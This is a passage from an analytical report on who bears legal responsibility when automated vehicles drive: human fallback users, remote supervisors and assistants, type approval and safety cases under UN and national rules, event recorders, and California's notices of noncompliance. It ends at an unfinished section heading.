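If a driving system disengages half a second before a crash, a human is in control at the moment of impact and may be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this situation. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. Similarly, the human operator protects the technology and the company that built it by absorbing the blame, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

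One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly and stalled the aircraft. But automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions. People who blame only the pilots may overlook a design that gave them the hardest part of the job without warning. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was in a similar position, since her job was to watch a machine that usually needed no help.

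William Widen and Philip Koopman, who proposed the "computer driver", see the same danger in American criminal law. *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) considers a car that speeds badly enough for it to be a felony, or runs a red light and kills somebody, without ever prompting the person inside to take over. Widen and Koopman argue that such cases disprove the industry's claim that existing law is sufficient. The British immunity would protect this person from prosecution for the driving. German law would treat her as the driver, but she could argue that the statute had allowed her to look away and that there was no obvious sign that she needed to step in.

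In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman (2023) discuss civil claims in the period when humans and computers share the driving. They want state law to recognise four modes of operation: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. Rules for moving between modes would determine when the computer driver or the human has primary responsibility for avoiding harm. In supervisory mode, a person monitors the computer's driving, as with today's driver assistance.

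Their main concern is contributory negligence, the argument that a person's own carelessness helped to cause an accident. After almost any crash involving a handover, a manufacturer could say that the occupant should have reacted sooner. Widen and Koopman want the statute to define when that argument is available, so that manufacturers cannot routinely use the complexity of the interaction to avoid liability. Their proposed period after a handover, during which the person cannot be at fault, serves the same purpose.

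Koopman's blog, Safe Autonomy (2023), adds two conditions for a person who supervises the computer. The car needs effective driver monitoring, and the person must intervene when she could reasonably be expected to know she should. The second condition resembles the German duty to react to obvious circumstances. Monitoring makes the duty to intervene fairer, because a car that detects she has stopped watching can warn her or stop before she has to intervene.

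### Whether a person without duties will stay available

The main objection to protecting the commuter from punishment for what the car does is that she would have less reason to stay awake, keep her phone within reach or listen for an alarm. The car's designers may be relying on her to do all three, so a broad immunity could protect her from unfair blame but make other people on the road less safe.

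Experiments suggest that availability is a problem, but not mainly because of a lack of legal duties. In one simulator study that the Bundesregierung describes, almost half the participants became tired after about half an hour of monotonous automated driving with nothing else to do. About a quarter showed strong signs of fatigue or briefly fell asleep. Tired drivers then braked too hard, steered badly and crashed more often. The participants had volunteered and knew that they might have to take over. The threat of a fine might have made some of them try harder, but the drive would have been just as monotonous.

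Other studies in the evaluation found that an interesting activity kept people more alert, which supports the decision in both countries to let the person stop watching the road. A stricter law that made the commuter watch the motorway for an hour might leave her less able to respond. Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device slows people down much more than looking at something with their hands free. Their results suggest that she should use a built-in screen, which can also go blank when she has to take over.

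The British Act addresses the objection by keeping one duty for the handover. The commuter does not have to supervise the car, but she loses her immunity if she ignores a valid demand to take over. This compromise is reasonable because the duty is clear and she receives notice of it. It works only if she can hear the alarm and act on it, so the rules on monitoring and warning time matter more than the size of the penalty.

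Relying on her would be unwise even then, because some people will faint, panic or sleep through the noise. The car therefore needs to reach a minimal risk condition without her. The better it can do this, the closer it comes to Level 4, and the weaker the case for punishing her when she fails to respond.

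## Human supervisors outside the vehicle

Nobody on board a taxi without a steering wheel can take over the driving. Some countries still want a human involved and put that person in a control room. Germany created such a post, called the technical supervisor, in a law that took effect on 28 July 2021, according to the law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021).

Germany passed the law a year before Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention entered into force, so it was still bound by the rule that every moving vehicle must have a driver. This helps to explain why the law requires a supervisor. Simmons & Simmons' *New German draft law on autonomous driving* explained that the vehicles would not need anyone to drive them, but that international rules still called for a responsible person. The supervisor was that person, though German law does not call the supervisor a driver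 and gives the role much narrower duties than a driver has.

### Germany's technical supervisor

The supervisor must be a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve manoeuvres for it. The vehicle must be able to drive within an approved area without anyone watching it constantly.

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the taxi's lane, and the only way past is across a solid white line. Under the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill that became the law, this would happen:

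1. The taxi cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, so it brings itself to a minimal risk condition.
2. It proposes a way past the lorry and sends the supervisor data about the situation.
3. The supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre.
4. If she approves, the taxi does the steering and braking itself.

In some other situations that the taxi cannot handle, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre herself. The taxi must check her instruction and reject it if it would endanger anyone, but she can always switch the software off.

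The supervisor also has to assess the vehicle's signals about its condition, and deactivate the driving system immediately when the vehicle indicates that this is necessary. If the taxi goes into a minimal risk condition, she must contact the passengers immediately and start any measures needed to keep traffic safe.

Nearly all these duties begin with a signal from the vehicle. When the taxi in the earlier example misread the red light, its software detected no problem and sent no signal. The supervisor had the power to stop the taxi, but she was allowed to be looking at something else, so she probably broke no duty.

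The supervisor must meet far stricter requirements than a driver. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance that sets out the details, requires a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, electrical or automotive engineering. It also requires training from the manufacturer, a driving licence for that class of vehicle and a fairly clean driving record.

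The supervisor may use helpers if the vehicle's keeper agrees. The helpers need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, and yearly training that ends with a practical test on simulated breakdowns. Those who approve manoeuvres also need a licence.

After a vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate why it did so, and whether it had to, before she lets it continue. If the cause was a defect, she must drive the vehicle manually until it is repaired. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, it must leave the road immediately, and she investigates afterwards.

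### The keeper and the manufacturer

German law gives separate duties to the keeper (*Halter*), who is usually the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense. The keeper must have the vehicle maintained, have it checked every day after a short test drive, and arrange a full inspection every 90 days. It must also appoint a qualified supervisor, or qualify as one itself, and provide suitable rooms and computer systems. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), by the digital industry association Bitkom, argues that vehicles that constantly diagnose themselves do not need a fixed 90-day inspection or a physical test drive.

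The manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks, show that its electronics are secure against attack, and formally declare that it meets the legal requirements. It must also report any tampering it discovers and offer training to the people who will operate the vehicle.

Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observed that the German law places responsibility mainly on keepers, and that a private person who wanted an autonomous car for her own use could hardly meet the requirements. This matters less for a taxi fleet, because the keeper would normally be a company.

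German law protects the supervisor from liability better than it protects a driver. It presumes that a driver was at fault in a crash unless she proves otherwise. A supervisor is liable only under ordinary negligence rules, if she culpably breached her own duties, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026). The vehicle's keeper is liable regardless of fault, and the keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor. An injured cyclist can therefore claim compensation without blaming the supervisor, which makes the supervisor less likely to become a moral crumple zone.

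Experience of the post in regular service is still limited. The Federal Motor Transport Authority told the research service on 27 April 2026 that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. Companies were running trials under separate rules, which require an on-site supervisor to monitor the vehicle constantly.

### Japan's permit and its supervisor

Japan amended its Road Traffic Act in April 2022 to create a category called "specified automated operation", which means running a vehicle without a driver. Anyone who wants to do this needs a permit and a designated supervisor to monitor the operation. The scheme took effect on 1 April 2023. According to the law firm Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, the police agency's draft rules covered what an applicant must submit, what the staff must be able to do and what equipment remote monitoring requires.

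The first service opened that spring in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture. Japan's economy ministry, METI (2023), reported that the vehicle received technical approval on 30 March, the operator got its permit on 11 May and the service began on 21 May. The operator, a company set up with the town's involvement, had applied for the permit to the prefecture's Public Safety Commission, which oversees the local police. Japan therefore assesses the vehicle and the organisation running it separately.

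The Japanese scheme also provides for a person who takes action at the scene. Many of the laws described so far do not, although a supervisor at a screen cannot put out a warning triangle or move a damaged taxi.

Japanese lawmakers focused on which of these operations to permit and which staff to require, and paid little attention to who the driver is. This seems sensible, because a permit can list each of the driver's duties without naming anyone as the driver.

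### Driving, advising and overseeing

Most control-room employees do not have a steering wheel. Remote staff may drive a vehicle, send it guidance, or oversee a whole fleet, and the legal consequences of these three jobs differ.

| | Remote driving | Remote assistance | Fleet oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Answers the vehicle's questions or suggests a path | Follows the service as a whole and deals with incidents |
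| Who must stop at a red light | The remote driver | The driving system | The driving system |
| Effect of a slow connection | May cause a crash | May cause a delay or outdated advice | Usually slight, except in an emergency |

Germany's technical supervisor assists when she approves a manoeuvre and oversees when she deals with a stopped taxi. She does not drive remotely, and *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, 2024) lists "no remote driving" among the principles of the 2021 law.

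Germany has had a separate ordinance on remote driving since December 2025. A draft published by the European Commission (2024) covers vehicles that a person outside steers using technical equipment, and leaves the rules on automated and autonomous driving unaffected. Most of the traffic code fits a remote driver as it stands, with hardly any need for a legal fiction, because she can brake for a red light, can be drunk or sober, and can lose her licence. The weak point is her connection to the vehicle. Some research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds is enough to make remote driving dangerous, and a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time.

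California adopted rules in April 2026 that also cover the other two kinds of work. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. For oversight, the state sets response times. A company must answer calls from police, fire and ambulance crews within 30 seconds. If local officials close off an emergency zone electronically, the company has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave. The manufacturer is responsible for meeting these limits and must work out how many people it needs on shift to do so.

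### What American companies have disclosed

Much of the public evidence on remote staff comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026 he sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The companies had an interest in making their vehicles look independent, and the senator was already critical of the industry, so both their answers and his conclusions call for some caution.

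Nearly all the companies said that their staff only advise. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless lorries act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so, and that nobody can steer them remotely. If no one answers its request, a lorry should still be able to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. May Mobility's staff approve the vehicle's proposed choices when these might take it outside its pre-approved behaviour, which is close to the German procedure.

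Tesla was the main exception. It replied that its staff normally advise but, as a last resort, may take direct control of a car that is stopped or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Because the same employee can switch from advising to driving, the law should assign duties according to what the employee is doing at the time rather than by job title.

Waymo, which gave the clearest staffing figures, said in its reply that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars. That is over 40 cars per person, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. When a car sends a request, the system passes it to an available assistant, who usually deals with it within seconds and then returns to the pool. The assistants do not watch particular cars, and Waymo said that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone replies.

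About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo was the only company of the seven with assistants overseas. The assistants in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences, and Waymo says it trains them in the road rules where its cars operate. A separate team, all in the United States, handles collisions, speaks to police and passengers, and arranges towing.

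*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats this as a serious risk and gives a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from American centres. The difference would matter a good deal for remote driving, but it matters less for advice that takes a person several seconds to give. Motional, which did not send the work overseas, reported a delay of 300 milliseconds from vehicle to assistant. An assistant's knowledge of the local rules seems more important than the delay, since a quick answer can still be wrong.

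Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, while Tesla's usually spend seven and a half hours at their screens. Both companies have programmes to manage fatigue, but the difference in hours suggests that the industry has not agreed on how long a person can do this work well.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often their staff help the vehicles. Waymo argued that the number of requests means little because its cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair point, but Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's plan, a figure that avoids this problem. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the assistants help only occasionally or are a regular part of the driving. On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate.

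### When a supervisor can change the outcome

A remote supervisor has most influence when the vehicle can wait for her. The taxi behind the broken-down lorry has stopped and sent her a question, so she can take ten seconds to look at the road before she answers.

By contrast, the supervisor had little chance of preventing the red-light violation. Even if she had been watching the right camera, she would have had perhaps a second or two to notice the mistake and send a command. With 40 vehicles to supervise, she would almost certainly have been watching something else. A law that held her responsible for the violation would allow someone to be prosecuted but would not make the junction safer.

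The remote supervisor becomes useful again after the crash, when she can call for help and tell the police where the taxi's documents are. If she learns that the cameras misread lights in low sun, she can also have the other taxis taken off the road before the same thing happens again. These are duties of a driver or a transport manager, and she can perform them quite well from a control room.

A supervisor who can influence a vehicle can also make things worse. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, American crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Waymo car followed it, perhaps because it had requested help on a point on which its software was uncertain,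 and the software had no better information to override the answer. The software is best able to reject advice that conflicts with clear sensor data, such as a path that would hit a pedestrian.

The assistant in the school bus incident may have been careless, but the company decided which questions she would get from the car, what she could see and how quickly she was expected to reply. Waymo says in its reply that it measures its assistants on handling time as well as correctness, and instantly withdraws their certification for mistakes. Retraining one assistant will not help much if the next one sees the same unclear picture.

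A supervisor can also end up supervising in name only. This could happen even in Germany, despite its strict qualifications for supervisors. The ordinance's sections on keepers and supervisors do not limit how many vehicles one supervisor may oversee, and the engineer whose name the authorities hold may have helpers who make all the decisions. Even a supervisor who handles every request herself may approve whatever the vehicle proposes if its proposals are nearly always right and another request is waiting.

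The authorities could check whether supervisors judge the traffic before approving a manoeuvre. The German federal government's bill requires vehicle keepers to record the number and times of approvals, as well as commands sent to the vehicle from outside. If a supervisor regularly approved manoeuvres within a second of receiving the proposals, she could hardly have been judging the traffic. It would also help to know how often supervisors reject proposals, though a low number might only mean that the proposals were good.

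Germany could instead let a company hold the post, which the law now reserves for a natural person. A company could supervise a taxi service all night, which no single engineer can do. The change would also put responsibility on the organisation that sets the staffing levels and designs the screens. But a company cannot itself look at a camera image and decide whether it is safe to cross a white line. Unless the law also required a qualified human to give each approval, the company could hand that decision to other software, and the vehicle would in effect be supervising itself.

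## Vehicle approval as a replacement for the driving licence

A technical supervisor does not drive the taxi, so the supervisor's engineering degree does not show that the taxi will stop at a red light. The state uses a driving test to check this for human drivers. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, and a learner who passes may drive almost anywhere for decades. Such a short test is enough because people are fairly alike. A learner who stops for a red light on a cloudy morning will almost certainly recognise one in low sun, and nobody needs to test whether she knows that a child may run after a ball.

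Software may lack abilities that a driving examiner assumes a person has. It could drive perfectly for an hour and then misread a traffic light that any learner would have understood. But engineers can test it at thousands of simulated junctions, and every car with the same software and sensors should respond in much the same way. Regulators therefore examine the vehicle's design and the company behind it, and one decision can cover every car built to that design.

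### Type approval and self-certification

The European Union and Japan use type approval. A manufacturer applies to a national authority, which checks the type of vehicle against technical rules, often with the help of a testing organisation. The manufacturer can then sell vehicles that match the approved type. Under a 1958 UN agreement, other members that apply the same rules recognise the approval.

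In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal official decides before a sale that the software can drive. The United States, China and Canada belong to another UN agreement, from 1998, under which countries jointly write global technical regulations. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes these regulations as non-binding templates, which each country must decide whether to adopt.

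Four sets of rules matter most for automated driving. Such rules also affect traffic law, because Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention allows a vehicle to operate without a driver only if it complies with those that apply.

| Rules | What they cover | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping at Level 3 | In force since January 2021 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in certain uses | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 |
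| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems at Level 3 and above | Approved by a UN forum in June 2026, not yet in force |
| Global technical regulation | The same systems | Adopted in June 2026, but each country must put it into its own law |

### From motorway traffic jams to car parks

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) was the first of these rules. It covers cars in which the activated system is "in primary control of the vehicle". At first the system could drive at no more than 60 km/h, and only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice meant motorway traffic jams. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. Even so, these cars have a much easier task than the taxi, which has to deal with junctions and cyclists.

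*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lets authorities approve vehicles that need no driver, such as shuttles on a fixed route. Before Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) grants an approval, it must have assessed the manufacturer and have a certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system, according to KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*. The EU limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year.

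The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected that the tests in the draft of this regulation concentrated on how the vehicle dealt with other vehicles and only occasionally included pedestrians and cyclists. This was a serious weakness in rules that would allow driverless vehicles into cities.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the limit on vehicle numbers, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may drive at up to 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in their path. This rule is stricter than asking whether a human could have avoided the collision, but it is realistic at such low speeds. The manufacturer alone is responsible for meeting the requirements, even if another company operates the parking service.

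The tests for these cars include placing the "smallest relevant object" behind a bend, at the top and bottom of a ramp, and in a parking space. The regulation defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies what that is. Under a literal reading, a system that could not detect a crawling toddler might be tested with a model of an older child. Approval authorities can set the pass criteria and demand additional tests, so they could correct this if they noticed it.

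### The status of the 2026 rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted a binding regulation and a global technical regulation on automated driving systems. UN News and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* both incorrectly reported that the regulation should enter into force in roughly a month.

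A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object to draft Regulation 185. If no more than one-fifth object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. Governments consent by staying silent, as they did with the Vienna Convention's amendment. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not yet apply the regulation, will not be bound by it when it takes effect.

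The global technical regulation needs no such waiting period, but it has no direct effect on manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin incorporating some or all of it into national law, or explain in writing why it cannot. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is already preparing mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4, with more detailed requirements than the UN text.

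### What the manufacturer has to show

The two UN texts share a technical core. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces records of the negotiations, in which Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in use. He explained that engineers could tune a system to pass a fixed list of tests, and that no list would cover everything that happens on a road.

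The safety management system is the set of procedures by which a company finds and deals with risks, from the first design to the last vehicle in service. Under draft guidance published by GlobalAutoRegs, authorities should check, among other things, who is in charge of safety and how the company involves its staff in a culture of safety. Driving examiners do not ask who taught the learner, but it makes sense for authorities to examine the company behind a vehicle, because the same company will keep changing the software after approval.

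The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. For the taxi, one claim might be that it stops at every red light within its operational design domain. The argument could be that its cameras read the lights correctly in all permitted conditions, and that it stops whenever it cannot read one. The manufacturer then needs evidence for both parts, which comes from three kinds of testing:

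- In simulation, engineers can try every angle of the sun at thousands of junctions. The results are useful only if low sun dazzles the simulated camera as it would a real one, so the manufacturer must also show that its simulator is credible.
- On a test track, the real taxi approaches a real traffic light while a dummy cyclist crosses in front of it.
- On public roads, the taxi meets situations that nobody thought of including in the other tests.

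The authority reviews this evidence and can run its own tests to confirm it. A safety case can look convincing and still be wrong if nobody considered low sun. Inside Global Tech says regulators will therefore audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. To do this, officials need to understand the technology well enough to notice which conditions are missing.

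After approval, the manufacturer must monitor how its vehicles perform and report significant safety events. This is one of the main advantages over a driving licence, since nobody systematically checks on most drivers after they pass. But the reporting duty has gaps. The vehicle must be able to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN texts' version of the minimal risk condition, and the manufacturer must report any failure to do so. An SAE proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), points out that the text does not require a report when the vehicle stops in an unsafe place. If the taxi stopped across the entrance to a fire station, it might have met the requirement, and the manufacturer would not have to report it under this part of the rules.

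### The people in the UN rules

The UN texts define several roles for humans, which the online glossary *Automated Driving Roles* summarises from the documents numbered ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137 and 139. "ADS user" is the general term, and only a human can be one. The other roles fall under it:

- An occupant is a user inside the vehicle.
- A driver is a user who performs some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time.
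- A fallback user is an occupant designated to take over the driving. Before the system finishes switching off, this person must be correctly seated, able to drive and in contact with the steering control.
- A passenger is a user who is neither a driver nor a fallback user.

Unlike NHTSA's 2016 letter to Google, these definitions do not make the software a driver. While the taxi drives itself with one person in the back, it has a passenger and no driver. The commuter reading on the motorway is a fallback user and becomes a driver when she takes over. Under German law she would be a driver throughout, so a person's role in the approval rules can differ from their role in traffic law.

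A fallback user must be inside the vehicle, so a manufacturer cannot get a car approved on the basis that an employee in a control room will take over when its software can no longer drive. This restriction is sensible because a remote supervisor can do little in a second or two.

The rules put most duties on the manufacturer but do not specify who pays a fine or compensates a cyclist. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, wants governments to make this clear, and argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

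### Rewriting the older rules

A driverless taxi must also have doors, brakes and lights that meet the ordinary vehicle rules, many of which assume a human driver. Google faced this problem in 2016 with the American requirement for a foot brake. The UN forum responded by amending around 90 regulations at the same meeting in June 2026. The Council of the EU's list of these regulations includes those on door latches, steering mechanisms and the brakes of heavy vehicles. According to UN News, the amendments keep the older regulations applicable to automated vehicles, including those without driver controls.

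A single clause could instead have deemed the automated driving system to be the driver wherever the word appears. That would have been quicker, but it would not have solved problems like Google's. Going through the rules one at a time lets experts ask what each was for. For example, brakes must stop the car whoever applies them, but a sun visor is useless if nobody needs to see the road.

The United States is making similar changes, but a few at a time. In September 2025 the Department of Transportation announced plans to amend the standards on gear selection, windscreen defrosting and wiping, and lighting for vehicles without manual controls. NHTSA had left the wiper question open in its 2016 letter to Google.

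In the meantime, manufacturers of vehicles that don't meet the standards need exemptions. In 2025 NHTSA extended an exemption programme from imported vehicles to American-built ones, and in August it let Zoox use the programme to demonstrate its vehicles, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Exemptions for vehicles on sale have long been limited to 2,500 vehicles a year for most manufacturers, so they are no substitute for changing the standards.

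The global technical regulation may eventually give the United States a federal test of driving ability as well. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on whether the draft conflicted with existing standards and how it might affect innovation, but this did not commit the agency to adopting any of it. If NHTSA did adopt the text under self-certification, manufacturers would presumably judge their own safety cases before the government examined them.

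### The competent and careful human driver

The new UN rules require an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver, like the attentive human in Widen and Koopman's proposal, is better than average. But "competent and careful" does not specify a reaction time or a crash rate.

For three motorway situations, UN Regulation 157 describes imaginary reference drivers that authorities can use as guidance on which crashes are preventable. The situations are another car cutting in, a car ahead changing lane to reveal a slower one, and the car ahead braking. One of these drivers takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 32 metres in those 1.15 seconds. If this driver would also have crashed, the crash counts as unpreventable, and the system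 need not have avoided it.

This method gives clear answers only for events that someone has modelled. It is much harder to say how a competent and careful human would respond to a mattress on the road or a police officer whose signals contradict the traffic lights. Each of these situations is rare, but a large fleet will meet many of them.

Crash statistics can measure safety without a model of each event, but serious crashes are too rare for the statistics to show before approval whether a system is safe enough. EU Regulation 2022/1426 suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible target for new systems. If deaths occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below the target, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death, because e^(−3) is roughly 0.05. A thousand taxis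 driving 20 hours a day would take about four years to reach that total, and if the software changed significantly in that time, the earlier hours might no longer count.

The benchmark also leaves open whether the system must match the human in every situation or only overall. Suppose the taxi prevents nine of every ten deaths that human drivers would have caused, but sometimes hits cyclists whom any careful person would have seen. It would meet the overall standard but not the stricter one. The overall standard would save more lives in this example, but the cyclists who were hit would have a reasonable complaint, and a fault that doesn't show in the overall figure could often be repaired.

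Draft guidance on the UN rules does not choose between these approaches. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the human driver as a general concept for comparison. Manufacturers may compare the system with a model driver, examine its behaviour or combine several methods, and the guidance does not presume that any method is better. Manufacturers should explain their choice and take account of national differences.

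Britain uses almost the same benchmark. To pass the self-driving test in the Automated Vehicles Act, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, "safely" and "legally". The Act defines "safely" as to an "acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as with an "acceptably low risk" of committing traffic infractions, which leaves the government to decide what is acceptable. A vehicle also fails if it needs somebody to watch the road and be ready to intervene immediately.

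The statement of safety principles, which Parliament has yet to approve, is meant to guide that decision. The Act requires its aims to include making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The second aim concerns overall road safety, so it might be met even if some vehicles drove badly in unusual situations, but the first suggests that such failures still matter.

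Critics think these phrases give engineers too little detail. BSI's *CAV safety benchmarking report 2021* (2021), from Britain's national standards body, reviewed the literature and found a lack of specific, numerical guidance for particular operating conditions. Advice written for humans was not precise enough for engineers. A learner told to leave plenty of room for a cyclist can work out what that means on a narrow street, but a programmer has to turn it into distances and speeds.

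A vague standard has some advantages. Courts have long judged people by what a reasonable person would do, and a fixed number could become too lenient as the technology improves. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN text emphasises the safety case rather than a single measure of performance. This lets an authority demand different evidence for a motorway lorry and a city taxi.

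The weakness is that the manufacturer chooses how to define the human driver its vehicle has to match, and under mutual recognition other countries may have to accept one authority's judgement of that definition. Officials have discussed a partial remedy for lane-keeping systems. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVRS Session 13*, an authority planning an approval for several territories would give the other authorities at least 30 days' notice so that they could review it. The industry associations OICA and CLEPA oppose making this compulsory. The proposal would be even more useful for the taxi, because local traffic rules and habits vary more in cities than on motorways.

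### What the recorder shows

After a crash, a human driver is usually asked what happened. An automated vehicle must instead carry a data storage system for automated driving, mainly to show whether the automated system was driving and when that changed. This differs from an ordinary crash recorder, which stores details such as speed and braking for a few seconds around an impact.

In a lane-keeping car, the device records when the system switches on or off, signals that a person must take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry has a time stamp accurate to within one second. If several events share a time stamp, the record must still show their order. Germany also requires these cars to store their position and the time whenever control passes between the system and a person.

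Suppose a camera photographs the commuter's car speeding at 8:14:37. If the record shows that she switched the system on at 8:02 and that it stayed on until 8:20, the system was driving. If she took over at 8:14:36, it is less certain who was driving, because the camera's clock and the car's may not be accurate enough to show which event came first.

She also needs access to the record. The draft guidance published by GlobalAutoRegs says that vehicles a person can drive should make activation and deactivation data available on a display, although data protection rules may restrict access to the exact times. Authorities should be able to retrieve the data through a publicly available standard, wherever the manufacturer stores them. *Automated Driving Roles* says that the UN texts let each country decide who else may have the data. If a country gave access only to the manufacturer and the police,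 the commuter would find it hard to prove that she was not driving.

Even a complete record does not settle who was at fault. If the system switches itself off half a second before a crash, an investigator who reads only the last entry will blame the commuter, even though the earlier entries show that she had no time to react.

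## Traffic tickets, prosecutions and compensation when no human was driving

Once the records show that the software was driving, officials and courts still have to decide who gets a ticket, who can be prosecuted and who compensates anyone injured. Finding someone to hold responsible in the driver's place is easiest for compensation, because that person or company only has to be able to pay, and hardest for serious crimes, because a prosecutor usually has to prove what somebody was thinking.

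### California's notice of noncompliance

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They did not ticket it, and said online that their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", Newsday reported. A sergeant said that the police could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* that a citation had to go to a licensed person because it counted against that person's licence.

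By then California had already passed a law to deal with the problem, Assembly Bill 1777 of 2024. Its author, Phil Ting, wanted to let the police ticket driverless cars. According to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*, legislators weakened the bill late in the process, so that officers can only report a violation. The report is called a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, and officers have been able to issue one since 1 July 2026. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure:

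1. A police officer who sees an alleged traffic violation may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
2. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the manufacturer's address.
3. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The limit is 24 hours if the officer has asked for a priority review because the driving looked dangerous.

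The DMV then reviews the incident and decides what, if anything, the manufacturer has to correct. It can ask for video of the stop and data on the car's speed, braking and steering. An officer who saw the taxi hit the cyclist would surely ask for a priority review.

The notice carries no fine. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, says that no penalties are specified and that it is unclear what the DMV may do after a notice. The DMV says it may restrict or suspend a company's permit if the company cannot correct a problem or keeps breaking the rules. But the memo to manufacturers mentions a risk to the permit only for submitting a notice late, so the clearest sanction, as in Texas, is for a paperwork failure.

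The procedure also relies on manufacturers to report their own violations. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, and the California State Assembly briefing notes that it is unclear how the police could check that a notice arrived. A company that failed to report a damaging notice would risk its permit, but only if someone found out. Automatically sending the DMV a copy would close this gap at almost no cost.

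### Whether a fine would help

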